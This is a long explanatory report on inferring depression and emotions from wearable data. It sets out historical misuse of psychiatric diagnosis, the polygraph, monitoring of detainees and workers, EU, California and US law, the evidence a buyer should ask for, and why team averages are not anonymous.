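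When the World Health Organization compared nine centres in 1973, it found that psychiatrists in Moscow and Washington diagnosed schizophrenia more broadly than those at the other seven, so a broad diagnosis was not in itself political. Some Soviet psychiatrists probably believed their diagnoses. But the category's vague boundaries made it easy to use against people the state already wanted to silence.

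The case of Pyotr Grigorenko, a general who defended the rights of the Crimean Tatars, shows how little an independent opinion could achieve. A commission in Tashkent found him sane in August 1969. Three months later, the Serbsky Institute in Moscow diagnosed a paranoid disorder with "reformist ideas", and considered his orderly behaviour and coherent speech compatible with that diagnosis. He remained in psychiatric hospitals until 1974. American psychiatrists who examined him after he left the country found no mental illness.

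The Soviet state needed psychiatrists to sign the diagnoses, and some refused. Semyon Gluzman, who helped write an independent report that found Grigorenko sane, spent seven years in a labour camp. A state that relied on automatic scores could do without many of these signatures, and an official could present the result as a measurement instead of an opinion. There is no evidence that any state has used inferred depression this way. A more accurate sensor would not prevent such misuse, because officials who want a false diagnosis can ignore a correct reading.

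### Why the polygraph survived

The polygraph, or lie detector, records breathing, pulse, blood pressure and skin conductance. Examiners infer deception from changes in these signals during questioning, but fear, anger or embarrassment can change them too. Wearables also measure several of these signals.

In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council reviewed 57 studies. In most of them, researchers questioned people about a specific incident, such as a staged theft. Polygraphs distinguished liars from truthful people at rates well above chance but well below perfection. The median AUC in the laboratory studies was 0.86, higher than wearables usually achieve when detecting depression in people whose data weren't used to train the model. The council considered this an overestimate of accuracy in real screening, where questions are vaguer and people may have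 learned to manipulate their responses.

It then applied a generous AUC of 0.90 to 10,000 government employees, of whom 10 are spies.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to protect innocent employees | 2 | 8 | 39 | 5% |

The council concluded that the test's accuracy was "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening". The Department of Energy later narrowed its screening, but the CIA, the NSA and the FBI still use polygraphs. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security used them to look for staff who had leaked information.

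Part of the reason is that a polygraph can be useful to an agency without being accurate. The council accepted that people who believe the test works may confess, or may never apply for the job. A mood monitor could have the same effect. If prisoners believe that a wristband can detect anger, they may hide their anger, and the prison may call the system a success because the wings seem calmer.

### When monitoring serves the people monitored

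States also have a duty to care for the people they detain or command, some of whom die because nobody notices they are in trouble. WYSU reported that more than 200 people died in Ohio's correctional facilities in 2022. The sheriff of Ashland County, Ohio, says almost 80% of people entering the jail there are on at least one drug. Someone in withdrawal can collapse between cell checks, and an alarm that brings a nurse within minutes could save their life.

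This argument is stronger for a pulse alarm than for a mood score, because the danger is immediate and a nurse can see at once whether the alarm was right. But the wristbands are "prone to false alarms", according to KUAF's *Can a biometric bracelet keep people from dying in jail?* (2025). Although the makers are confident in them, Dorchester found that one manufacturer, OMNI, had no data to release on whether its system saves lives.

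Public health agencies can sometimes use data from wearables without identifying anyone. In a 2020 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Radin and colleagues used resting heart rate and sleep data from more than 47,000 Fitbit users to improve estimates of flu-like illness in five American states. Officials needed only a weekly figure for each state. A similar estimate of distress could help a government decide where to open clinics, if the signal were reliable enough.

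Soldiers are harder to help because they have good reason to hide distress. Warner and colleagues found in 2011 that soldiers returning from combat reported depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often in an anonymous survey as on the army's official screening form. This supports passive sensing, since the official form fails to detect some cases, but it also suggests that soldiers hide their symptoms because of what happens when the army finds out. Pentagon rules tell clinicians not to inform a commander that someone has sought mental health care, with exceptions such as a risk of suicide or harm to the mission. A depression score inferred from body data would bypass that protection if it went straight to the commander.

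Whether monitoring amounts to care therefore depends largely on who receives the alert. It has to reach someone who can help, but Fulton County's jail had no full-time healthcare provider when it bought its wristbands. Whoever receives the alert should not also decide on discipline, because guards could mistake a medical crisis for drug use, as Dorchester warns. People should be able to decline monitoring without losing anything, or the programme isn't voluntary. Because wearers may be in jail awaiting trial, courts would also have to keep the readings out of any case against them.

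Few of these conditions are secure in American jails. *U.S. jails expand continuous biometric monitoring as data rules lag* (Kimery, 2026) reports that rules on consent, retention and secondary use remain inconsistent. Dorchester adds that wearers can't see their own health data. 4Sight Labs promises never to share the data with outside parties, but it lets each jail decide how long to keep them. In *Data Privacy*, the company recommends a reasonable period, partly because the data have helped agencies defend themselves against lawsuits over incidents in custody. This use of the data is a modest example of function creep. Accurate records may well clear a jail that did nothing wrong, but they could equally show that staff ignored an alarm, and the jail controls whether they still exist when a family asks for them.

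## What do current laws forbid, and what do they leave open?

The European Union and California have banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions. Neither ban mentions depression, so whether they cover depression scores depends largely on whether such a score counts as an inference about emotion. The other limits come mostly from older laws on health data, disability and medical devices.

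### The European ban at work

The EU's AI Act bans some practices and attaches duties to others, which it classes as high-risk. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has made it illegal to sell, introduce or use AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related. The original 2021 proposal did not include this ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. Like the Act's other bans, it covers a practice and not a technology, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, so software that is illegal in an office may be legal in a clinic.

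*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* is the main guide to these terms. The Commission defines "emotion" broadly to include sadness, anger, shame and satisfaction, but not physical states such as pain and fatigue. Software may count how often a newsreader smiles, but it may not conclude that the newsreader is happy. The Commission also defines "workplace" broadly, to cover job applicants, contractors, trainees and volunteers.

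The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data. The Commission counts heartbeats, EEG, voice, gait and typing rhythm as biometric data, even if they could not identify anyone, but does not count the content of a written text.

| Use of AI at work | The Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Tracking call-centre workers' anger by webcam and voice | Banned |
| Tracking the anger of the customers who call them | Outside this ban |
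| Inferring emotions from how someone types | Banned |
| Inferring emotions from what someone writes | Outside this ban |
| Warning a driver about fatigue | Not emotion recognition |
| Measuring anxiety in people who work with dangerous machines | Allowed if strictly necessary for safety |
| Detecting burnout or depression | Banned |

The Commission reads both exceptions narrowly. The therapeutic exception covers only medical devices with a CE mark, which shows that a device meets EU requirements. General monitoring of stress or wellbeing does not qualify. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer relying on either exception has to show that nothing less intrusive would work, and may not use the data for anything else, such as judging performance.

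### Is depression an emotion?

The Commission's answer, in the last row of the table, does not bind the courts. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, and a company selling depression scores would have some arguments to make there.

In the same guidelines, the Commission states that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition. Low mood accounts for only three of the PHQ-9's 27 points, so a model that predicts the total from sleep, steps and heart rate variability is arguably estimating an illness rather than an emotion.

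The Commission's position still looks stronger. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) mentions sickness as an example of a physical state, which suggests that the Commission had physical illness in mind. The Act lists sadness as an emotion, and low mood is a main symptom of depression. If a medical label were enough to avoid the ban, a company could rename its sadness detector a depression detector and keep selling it to employers. The Commission has already ruled out a similar relabelling by treating an "angry attitude" as an emotion.

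Even if a court sided with the company, the Act would probably still cover the score. Under the European Commission draft, a system that analyzes patients' gait for early signs of disease is high-risk because it sorts people by a health state inferred from biometric data. A depression score based on heart rate and movement fits that description. Employers could then use it, but only subject to requirements such as risk management, data quality checks and human oversight.

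The bigger gap is data that may not be biometric. The ban does not cover an employer that looks for low mood in the wording of emails. Location and screen time, which many of the phone studies used, are harder to classify. They describe behaviour, but a court might not treat them as the kind of bodily or behavioural characteristic the Act refers to. Separate high-risk rules cover AI that evaluates workers' performance or behaviour, so a tool outside the ban could still be subject to those rules.

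### New dates and little enforcement

The duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems including emotion recognition and, as the National Law Review notes, AI used in employment and law enforcement. For AI in products such as medical devices, the duties begin in August 2028. The date of the workplace ban did not change.

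Under the amended rules, a system already on the market in December 2027 has to meet the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a mood-monitoring watch before December 2027 may therefore never have to meet them. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

In general, Article 50 already requires anyone lawfully using emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises businesses to review their notices.

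A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines*. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €70 million. An authority must investigate before it can impose a fine. Member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities and contact points, but by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Nineteen months after the bans took effect, Denmark's regulator announced that it had finished its first inspections for banned practices (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

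### Europe's rules on health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, treats information about a person's physical or mental health as a special category of data. Organisations may process such data only if one of a short list of exceptions applies. This rule does not depend on whether depression is an emotion, so a depression score can be both health data under the GDPR and an emotional inference under the AI Act.

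This protection covers inaccurate scores too. European data-protection authorities took the view in 2015 that a conclusion about someone's health is health data whether or not it is accurate. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that orders for pharmacy medicines count as health data even though the buyer is only probably the person who will take them. If Ines, the invented accountant, worked in Paris, the flag she received while she had flu would be health data about her.

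Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but it must be freely given, and regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Another exception covers occupational medicine practised under a professional duty of secrecy. It could allow a company doctor to assess Ines, but not to pass her score to her manager.

The GDPR also gives Ines some ways to find and challenge a mistake. She can ask for a copy of her data, including any score inferred from it, and object to some uses of that data. With narrow exceptions, nobody may rely on an automated system alone to make a decision that seriously affects her. These rights are useful only if she suspects that a score exists.

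In 2022, Hungary's data-protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €670,000) under the GDPR for using software to analyse emotions in recorded customer service calls.

### California's AB 1883

California's governor signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state, or to collect neural data. The text gives no start date. California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, so the ban should begin on 1 January 2027.

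AB 1883 covers more kinds of data than the European ban, which is limited to biometric data. It defines a surveillance tool as almost anything that collects employees' data, communications or behaviour by means other than a person watching, so it covers software that infers mood from emails. But it protects only employees, defined as people employed by an employer, so unlike the European ban it appears to leave out job applicants. If so, a company could still use software to judge candidates' emotions in interviews.

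The law does not define "emotional state". An employer could argue, as in Europe, that depression is an illness rather than an emotional state, and California has no official guidelines to the contrary. An early version of the law would have addressed this argument by also restricting inferences about disability, but legislators removed that part.

Neural data means information obtained by measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, but not information inferred from non-neural data. An EEG headset clearly collects neural data, but a watch probably doesn't, because it measures blood flow, and any conclusion about the nerves that control the heart is inferred from that. Skin conductance is harder to classify because nerves drive sweating, but the sensor measures the skin.

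The safety provision is the least clear part of AB 1883. The bill does not stop an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could mean that a tool may infer emotions if its purpose is safety, or that a safety tool is lawful only if it does not infer emotions. The second reading would make the provision redundant.

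The bill's history supports the first reading. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes an earlier version whose safety exception expressly excluded AI that infers emotional states. The final text drops that exclusion, and it does not define safety or restrict what else an employer may do with the data. An employer could try to justify depression scores as suicide prevention, and the Commission's guidelines are designed to block that argument.

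Legislators removed other protections as the bill advanced. The May 2026 version, described in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), also banned inferences drawn from gait, banned inferences about legally protected activity such as union organising, and restricted facial recognition. Late amendments removed workers' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, but a remaining clause mentions employees recovering penalties, and lawyers may test what it allows.

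Penalties are up to $500 per violation, but the text does not define what counts as a single violation. For an employer that monitors 10,000 workers, the maximum would be $5 million if monitoring each worker is a separate violation, or $500 if the whole programme counts as one. Courts can also order an employer to stop and award punitive damages and legal fees.

The rules also apply to state and local governments as employers. The exemptions cover work on aircraft for the national airspace and on military, space or national security products, but only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with federal law or a federal contract.

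A second bill, SB 947, would restrict how employers use automated results. *California Closes Legislative Session*, written while the bill awaited the governor's decision, gives a start date of 1 July 2027 if it is signed. Employers could not discipline or dismiss anyone based solely on an automated system. If they relied primarily on one, a human would have to corroborate the decision and the worker would have to receive notice.

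With notice, workers would at least know that a score had contributed to the decision. But losing late shifts, as Ines did in the burnout example, or missing a promotion might not count as discipline or dismissal. Corroboration could also be weak if the manager has already seen the flag and lets it influence how they interpret everything else.

### American federal law

The United States has no federal counterpart to these bans. The closest federal law is the Americans with Disabilities Act, which limits medical examinations by employers with at least 15 workers.

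| Stage | When an employer may require a medical examination |
|---|---|
| Before a job offer | Never |
| After an offer, before work starts | If everyone entering the same kind of job has one |
| During employment | If it is job-related and consistent with business necessity |

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the Act, defines a medical examination as a test that seeks information about someone's physical or mental impairments or health. A depression score seems to fit that definition, and an employer can't avoid the rule by calling the score something else. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a company said it had used a psychological test to measure personality traits in candidates for promotion. A federal appeals court held that the test was a medical examination because it was designed, at least partly, to reveal mental illness.

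Screening 10,000 applicants for depression before making any offers and rejecting those flagged, as in the earlier hiring example, would therefore probably be illegal. This applies even to applicants who were wrongly flagged, because the Act also protects people whom an employer treats as having an impairment. The law is less clear on tools that score "energy" or "enthusiasm" from the voice, which may give depressed people low scores even if the employer never seeks medical information. Those applicants could still challenge such a tool for screening out people with a disability, but they would first have to find out how it worked.

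The Act allows voluntary examinations as part of a health programme, and the employer may generally see only results that don't identify anyone. It is unclear how voluntary such a programme must be. A court struck down, with effect from 2019, the EEOC's limits on financial rewards for taking part, and the agency seems not to have replaced them. In December 2024 the EEOC published a fact sheet warning that collecting data from wearables could count as a medical examination. It appears to have since taken the fact sheet down, but the Act has not changed.

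Whether the federal health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), protects data depends on who holds them, not on how sensitive they are. HIPAA binds health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle data for them. It covers a pulse reading in a hospital's records, but usually not the same reading held by a watch company. It also doesn't cover the records a company keeps as an employer. If the employer's health insurance plan runs a wellbeing programme, however, HIPAA applies to the plan's data.

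The Federal Trade Commission fills part of the gap. It can act against companies that break their privacy promises, and it requires many health apps to report unauthorised disclosures. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million over claims that it had shared users' mental health information with advertisers. Some states offer more protection, but Washington's consumer health data law, one of the strongest, does not cover people acting as employees.

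The FDA regulates products according to what their makers intend them to do. Software intended to diagnose a disease is a medical device. Under its guidance, revised in January 2026, the FDA leaves low-risk products alone if their makers claim only that the products support general wellness, such as by helping people relax or manage stress.

The line between wellness products and medical devices has recently shifted in manufacturers' favour. In July 2025 the FDA warned the maker of the Whoop wristband that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. The revised guidance allows some watches to estimate blood pressure for wellness purposes.

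A company can therefore usually turn heart rate data into a "stress score" and sell it without review, but it would need authorisation to report "probable depression" from the same data. Kintsugi ran out of money before finishing that process. An employer can buy the stress score and privately treat it as a sign of depression. The FDA does not regulate how managers interpret a wellness product, so nobody has to show that the score indicates depression.

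### Three cases

| Case | European Union | California from January 2027 | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stress dashboard for managers | Banned, unless stress creates a specific danger | Probably banned, except perhaps for safety | Probably lawful if voluntary and anonymous, doubtful if compulsory |
| A voluntary depression alert that only the worker sees | Probably banned if the employer provides it | Unclear | Lawful as a voluntary programme, but the software probably needs FDA authorisation |
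| A police force that scores detainees' moods | Outside the workplace ban, but subject to other limits | Outside AB 1883 | No specific ban |

**The stress dashboard.** Even if managers saw only team averages, the dashboard would be illegal in Europe, because the system would still infer each person's state. The European Commission's guidelines list software that monitors teams' emotional tone on video calls as banned. A dashboard for people handling dangerous chemicals might qualify for the safety exception, but not one for accountants. In California, the maker could argue that stress is a bodily reaction and not an emotional state. Elsewhere in the United States, the main question is whether taking the readings counts as seeking information about workers' health. If it does, the employer can't make people wear the watch without a job-related reason, and a named ranking of the most stressed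 staff would be hard to defend.

The Commission's statement on detecting depression at work has no exception for voluntary use. Yet the same guidelines allow a call centre to use emotion recognition for personal training if human resources staff never see the results and the results don't affect the person's job. The employer's best argument is that an alert only Ines can see resembles that training tool. But the Commission made that allowance for training, and it says the opposite about detecting depression.

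The strictness protects workers from promises of secrecy they can't check, but it means Europe may forbid the version of workplace monitoring most likely to help someone. Ines could still buy a mood-monitoring watch herself. The European Commission draft doesn't treat such a watch as banned, but it does treat it as high-risk, even if only the wearer sees the results. A clinic could also offer her an approved device as part of her care.

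California's text has no exception for consent or private results either. It forbids an employer to "use" a tool on employees, and a court would have to decide whether that covers an employer that pays for a service but never receives the results. The answer may depend on whether the company hands out a watch or only reimburses a subscription.

Europe's workplace ban on emotion recognition would protect police officers but not the people they detain. The European Commission's draft lists police body cameras that flag aggression from posture and faces as high-risk, and software that scores detainees' moods would probably be high-risk too. A police force that buys such software before December 2027 could have until August 2030 to meet the rules for high-risk systems. Police may not have to tell people about the software if the law permits them to use it to investigate or prevent crime.

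For detainees, a separate European directive on police data also applies. It allows the processing of health data only where strictly necessary, with safeguards and normally a basis in law. The AI Act also bans predictions that someone will commit a crime if those predictions are based solely on profiling or personality traits. Using the score to call a nurse would be much easier to justify than using it to decide who is dangerous. The workplace and education ban might also apply if detainees work in a prison workshop or attend classes, because the Commission defines both places broadly. However, its guidelines don't discuss prisons.

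In the United States, AB 1883 covers a police force only as an employer. The Constitution requires jails to respond to serious medical needs, which gives them a lawful reason to monitor someone at risk of suicide. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids jails to discriminate against disabled prisoners. Neither rule clearly stops an officer from recording a mood score and showing it to a judge deciding bail. A detainee could argue that relying on an untested score denies due process, but would need to know about the score and have a lawyer able to challenge it.

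## What should be shown before such a system is used on anyone?

Because the law often requires no proof that a mood score works, buyers and the people they monitor have to ask for it themselves. The table lists what to ask for, starting with what is easiest to check. If a system fails one check, there is little point in going on to the next.

| Evidence to ask for | Fault it catches |
|---|---|
| A stated purpose, user and reference standard | A score developed for one use, or one meaning of "depression", and sold for another |
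| A test on people and sites absent from training | A model that recognises individuals, clinics or campuses |
| A lower error than a simple baseline, on later data | Sensors that add nothing to what a person's past scores predict |
| The PPV at the local base rate | Mostly false flags in a mostly healthy group |
| Error rates for each group | A good average that hides poor results for some people |
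| A trial in which flagged people end up better off | Correct flags that lead to no benefit, or to harm |

### What the medical checklists cover

Two checklists for medical prediction models cover much of what should be shown. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report. It covers only reporting, so a paper can include every item and still describe a useless model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions for judging how well developers built a model and how fairly they measured its accuracy.

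Researchers often don't follow the reporting list. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, a 2026 review, found low adherence, especially for machine-learning models. Studies of wearables also do badly on the quality questions. Sun, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, applied PROBAST+AI to ten studies of people who were pregnant or had recently given birth, and rated 12 of 15 assessments as high concern or high risk of bias. None of the studies had tested a model on an independent group or checked its calibration. The highest accuracy, 98.7%, came from a conference paper that didn't name its devices or use a recognised questionnaire.

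**Purpose.** Collins and colleagues ask developers to state whom a model is for, who will use it, what it predicts, and how they chose any thresholds. For the watch worn by Ines, the invented accountant, a developer might write: "This model estimates whether an adult with a past depressive episode would score 10 or more on the PHQ-9 this week. Only the wearer sees the result, to help decide whether to contact a doctor." Under that statement, her manager could not use the model. Moons and colleagues also ask assessors to judge whether a model suits their own intended use, so an employer who borrows a clinic's model could fail this check even if the model is accurate.

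A system should be tested on people and sites that were not used to develop it. PROBAST+AI, a checklist by Moons and colleagues, includes questions about data leakage and about whether every input would be available when someone uses the model. The second question would expose the rescaling of recordings by the wearer's diagnosis, which isn't known at that point. But the checklist allows assessors to rate the risk of bias as low after internal validation alone if the dataset was large. A buyer should therefore also ask for results from a workplace or clinic like their own, obtained without retraining the model. Collins and colleagues write that there is "no such thing as a validated prediction model", and a new device, software update or workforce is a reason to test again.

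Neither checklist covers whether a model predicts better than a person's own past average. Moons and colleagues advise assessors to name a comparator model, but none of their 34 questions covers the result of that comparison. A study could therefore do well on both lists without showing that its sensor data improve the predictions. Buyers should ask for the errors of three simple predictions on the same later data: the person's past average, their most recent score, and a model given only age, sex and the date.

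**Local base rate.** Developers often balance their training data by copying depressed cases or dropping non-depressed ones. Moons and colleagues ask assessors to check that the developers then recalibrated the scores. They also ask about net benefit, which is the number of correct flags minus the number of false flags, with the false flags weighted by their relative harm. If nine false flags do as much harm as one correct flag does good, the net benefit is the number of correct flags minus a ninth of the number of false ones. The table applies this to the earlier example of 10,000 workers, 800 of whom are depressed.

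| Test | Correct flags | False flags | Net benefit if nine false flags cancel one correct flag | Net benefit if one false flag cancels one correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection model (0.89, 0.93) | 712 | 644 | 640 | 68 |
| Episode model (0.86, 0.65) | 688 | 3,220 | 330 | −2,532 |
| Near chance (0.52, 0.52) | 416 | 4,416 | −75 | −4,000 |
| Flag everyone | 800 | 9,200 | −222 | −8,400 |

A negative number means that flagging nobody would be better. The episode model is useful if a false flag leads only to a private message, but harmful if a false flag hurts someone as much as a correct flag helps.

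Collins and colleagues ask for accuracy to be reported for key groups, with confidence intervals. To measure a sensitivity of about 0.70 to within five percentage points, a developer needs about 320 depressed people in each group. At a base rate of 8%, that means recruiting about 4,000 people per group, unless the developer seeks out depressed participants. Measuring it to within ten points takes about 80 depressed people per group, but many of the studies that tested on new people had fewer than 80 participants in total.

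**A trial** should show that the system helps people recover, because earlier detection alone is not enough. In one study in the perinatal review, an app cut the average time to identify postpartum depression from 26.9 days to 11.8. That could help, but it doesn't show that the mothers recovered sooner. The app also used weekly questionnaires and daily diaries, so the passive data may have contributed little.

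A trial should also copy the conditions people will face in practice. If managers will see the flags, managers in the trial have to see them too. If an ethics committee refused to allow that, it would be hard to justify a company doing it to its staff without a trial.

### Keeping scores away from people who could misuse them

Accuracy alone doesn't prevent misuse. Limits on who holds the data address this problem, but each of them can fail.

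| Arrangement | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scores stay on the person's own device | A central store that managers, hackers or officials could search | A backup copies them elsewhere, or a manager asks to see the screen |
| No access for the employer or police | Use in hiring, staff reviews or investigations | A court orders the provider to hand over what it holds |
| A fixed deletion date | Old readings being used years later | Copies survive, or a lawsuit obliges the company to keep them |
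| Free withdrawal | Penalties for leaving, and collection after a change of mind | The employer can see who left |
| A right to have a score disregarded | A wrong score outweighing the person's own account | The person never learns of the score, or the manager can't forget it |

A contract that promises secrecy doesn't override a valid court order. The provider is better protected if it has nothing readable to hand over, either because it keeps no copy or because it keeps an encrypted one that only the wearer can unlock. A court could still order the wearer to produce the data, for example in a dispute over an injury. The Canadian Union of Public Employees' *Wearable tracking and biometric monitoring* warns that an employer could use such readings to blame an accident on a worker's fatigue or stress instead of an unsafe workload.

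A company that buys the provider may get both the stored data and control of the software. It could change the privacy terms or issue an update that uploads scores previously stored only on the watch. A 30-day deletion rule would limit the new owner to a month of past readings per person. A contract can also require the new owner to ask for fresh consent and delete the data of anyone who doesn't reply, but someone has to enforce the contract.

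Technology can't stop Ines from showing her screen to a manager who asks. A law or union agreement could forbid managers from asking, and a watch that keeps no history would leave her with little to show at an annual review. Neither would remove the pressure on her when colleagues share good scores voluntarily.

Withdrawing from a monitoring system does not always stop all use of a person's data. Microsoft's *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings* describes an opt-out for Viva Insights, which analyses emails, meetings and calls, not body signals. Opting out removes someone's behavioural data from future individual-level reports, but not from aggregated ones. To make leaving a wellbeing programme safer, an employer could pay an independent provider a flat fee and never learn who takes part.

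A right to have a score disregarded means little unless someone who hasn't seen the score makes the decision again from other evidence. The person scored also needs a record of who viewed it. Otherwise, Ines could win the right to have her score ignored and still lose a promotion because a manager remembers it.

These protections can also conflict. Deleting data on schedule may destroy the evidence Ines needs to challenge a decision, so she should be able to keep her own copy. If scores stay on people's devices, the developer can't count errors by group, so it would have to recruit volunteers willing to share their scores and questionnaire answers with researchers.

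### Why a team average is not anonymous

Employers who promise to look only at team averages can still work out one person's score. Suppose ten people's stress scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, average 60. One of them goes on leave, and the other nine average 57. The ten scores add up to 600 and the nine to 513, so the absent person scored 87. OpenDP's *Differencing Attack*, a tutorial for privacy software, uses the same subtraction to recover one person's income.

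The answer is exact only if the other nine scores haven't changed. If each drifts independently by about 5 points, the estimate will typically be off by about 15. But some dashboards might let a manager filter a single week's data, to exclude people on leave, for example, and then there is no drift. Rounding gives little protection in a group this small. If the dashboard shows both averages as whole numbers, the missing score must still be between 77.5 and 96.5. Even one average can be revealing, because if ten people average 98, none can have scored below 80.

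A common protection is a minimum group size, such as the five people Microsoft requires in Viva Insights. This stops a manager from requesting the "average" of one person, but the manager can still work out that person's value by comparing the average for a group of ten with the average for the other nine, since both groups are large enough. According to *Diffix*, a paper on anonymising databases, researchers have understood since 1972 that such a rule is inadequate.

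Cook, a data-privacy consultant, calls even a minimum group size of 1,000 records naive. If the average for 1,000 people falls from 60.000 to 59.973 when one person is left out, that person scored about 87. Software could block requests for the averages of two groups that differ by only a few people, but two managers could each request one average and compare them. Larger minimums also make the averages less useful. With a minimum of ten, a team of eight gets no average, and merging it with other teams may hide that it is struggling.

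A stronger protection, differential privacy, adds a random number to each published figure. A setting called ε (epsilon) determines how strong the protection is. Ines's score of 87 can make any published figure at most e^ε times as likely as it would be with any other score. OpenDP suggests an ε of 1 as a rule of thumb, which limits the ratio to about 2.7. For the average of n scores between 0 and 100, a standard method adds a random number with an average size of 100/(n × ε).

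Each new figure reveals a little more about the same people, so the values of ε add up. An employer that publishes weekly averages has to use an ε of 1/52 each time to keep the yearly total at 1.

| People in the group | Average noise, one figure a year | Average noise, weekly figures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | 520 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 52 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 5.2 points |
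| 10,000 | 0.01 points | 0.5 points |

The noise added by differential privacy would make weekly averages for a team of ten useless on a 100-point scale. More refined methods need somewhat less noise, but still far too much for a team that small. A weekly figure for a whole company of 10,000 people would still be accurate. Differential privacy can therefore be used to check whether stress rose across the company after a reorganisation, but not whether one manager's team needs help.

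OpenDP's demonstration uses data on about 1,000 people with an average income of $34,414. With noise added, the average came out at $31,825, about 8% too low. Working out one person's income from the noisy average gave about $2.6 million, although that person had earned nothing.

Differential privacy guarantees only a limit on how much each figure shown to managers can reveal, and that limit depends on ε and the number of figures. Microsoft nonetheless advertises that it ensures individuals can "never be identified" from those figures. NIST, the US standards agency, published guidelines in 2025 to help organisations judge such claims, and warns that there is no simple way to balance privacy with usefulness. Adding noise to published averages also does not necessarily protect the individual scores on the provider's server, according to NIST slides on the draft guidelines.

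### Safeguards or a ban?

Supporters of workplace wearables argue that good rules can make them acceptable. *Wearable Devices Methodology* (Massaro, Yu and Christopoulos, 2026) presents them as a way to measure stress and wellbeing more often than surveys can, within ethical limits. The University of Surrey lists the principles they propose, including informed consent, anonymisation, employee autonomy and collecting as little data as possible. Yu and Christopoulos (2026) add strict access controls and say companies should not use the devices simply to monitor productivity. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, asks employers in *Smart wearables for workplace safety* to involve workers from the start and keep humans in charge of decisions.

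This position accounts for the harm that not measuring can cause. A ban on monitoring protects nobody when a driver is falling asleep, and a ban on depression alerts would take a free service away from workers who want one. But the Surrey researchers found that organisations frequently lack consistent policies for protecting the data, so the principles describe what employers could do more than what they usually do.

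People who favour a ban, such as De Stefano, base their argument on the employer's power. The employer chooses and pays the provider, and can change the terms when the contract is renewed. A worker who suspects a breach may have to complain to that same employer. CUPE treats any employer-provided device as employer monitoring, even if the programme is called voluntary.

A ban also spares people from having to refuse scoring, which could itself reveal something about them. An inspector can more easily find out whether a company has bought mood-scoring software than whether a manager glanced at a score before a staff review. But a ban works only if companies can't escape it by relabelling their products.

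Chowdhary and colleagues take a position between the two. Their findings support the argument about power, but they look for ways to improve consent and don't demand a ban. They asked their focus groups about a clearer consent screen, a conversation with a manager and a developer before signing up, and a law on employees' health data. Participants wanted changes to both the technology and the policies around it.

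The choice between safeguards and a ban on employer use depends largely on whether the employer needs to be involved. A fatigue alarm has to work in the employer's lorry, so safeguards are the realistic option. Treatment for depression comes from a clinician, and a health service could supply the watch without the employer knowing. Where such a service exists, workers lose little if employers are excluded, and the scores are kept from the party with the most reason to misuse them. But in countries where people get their healthcare through their jobs, a ban could leave some workers with no service at all.
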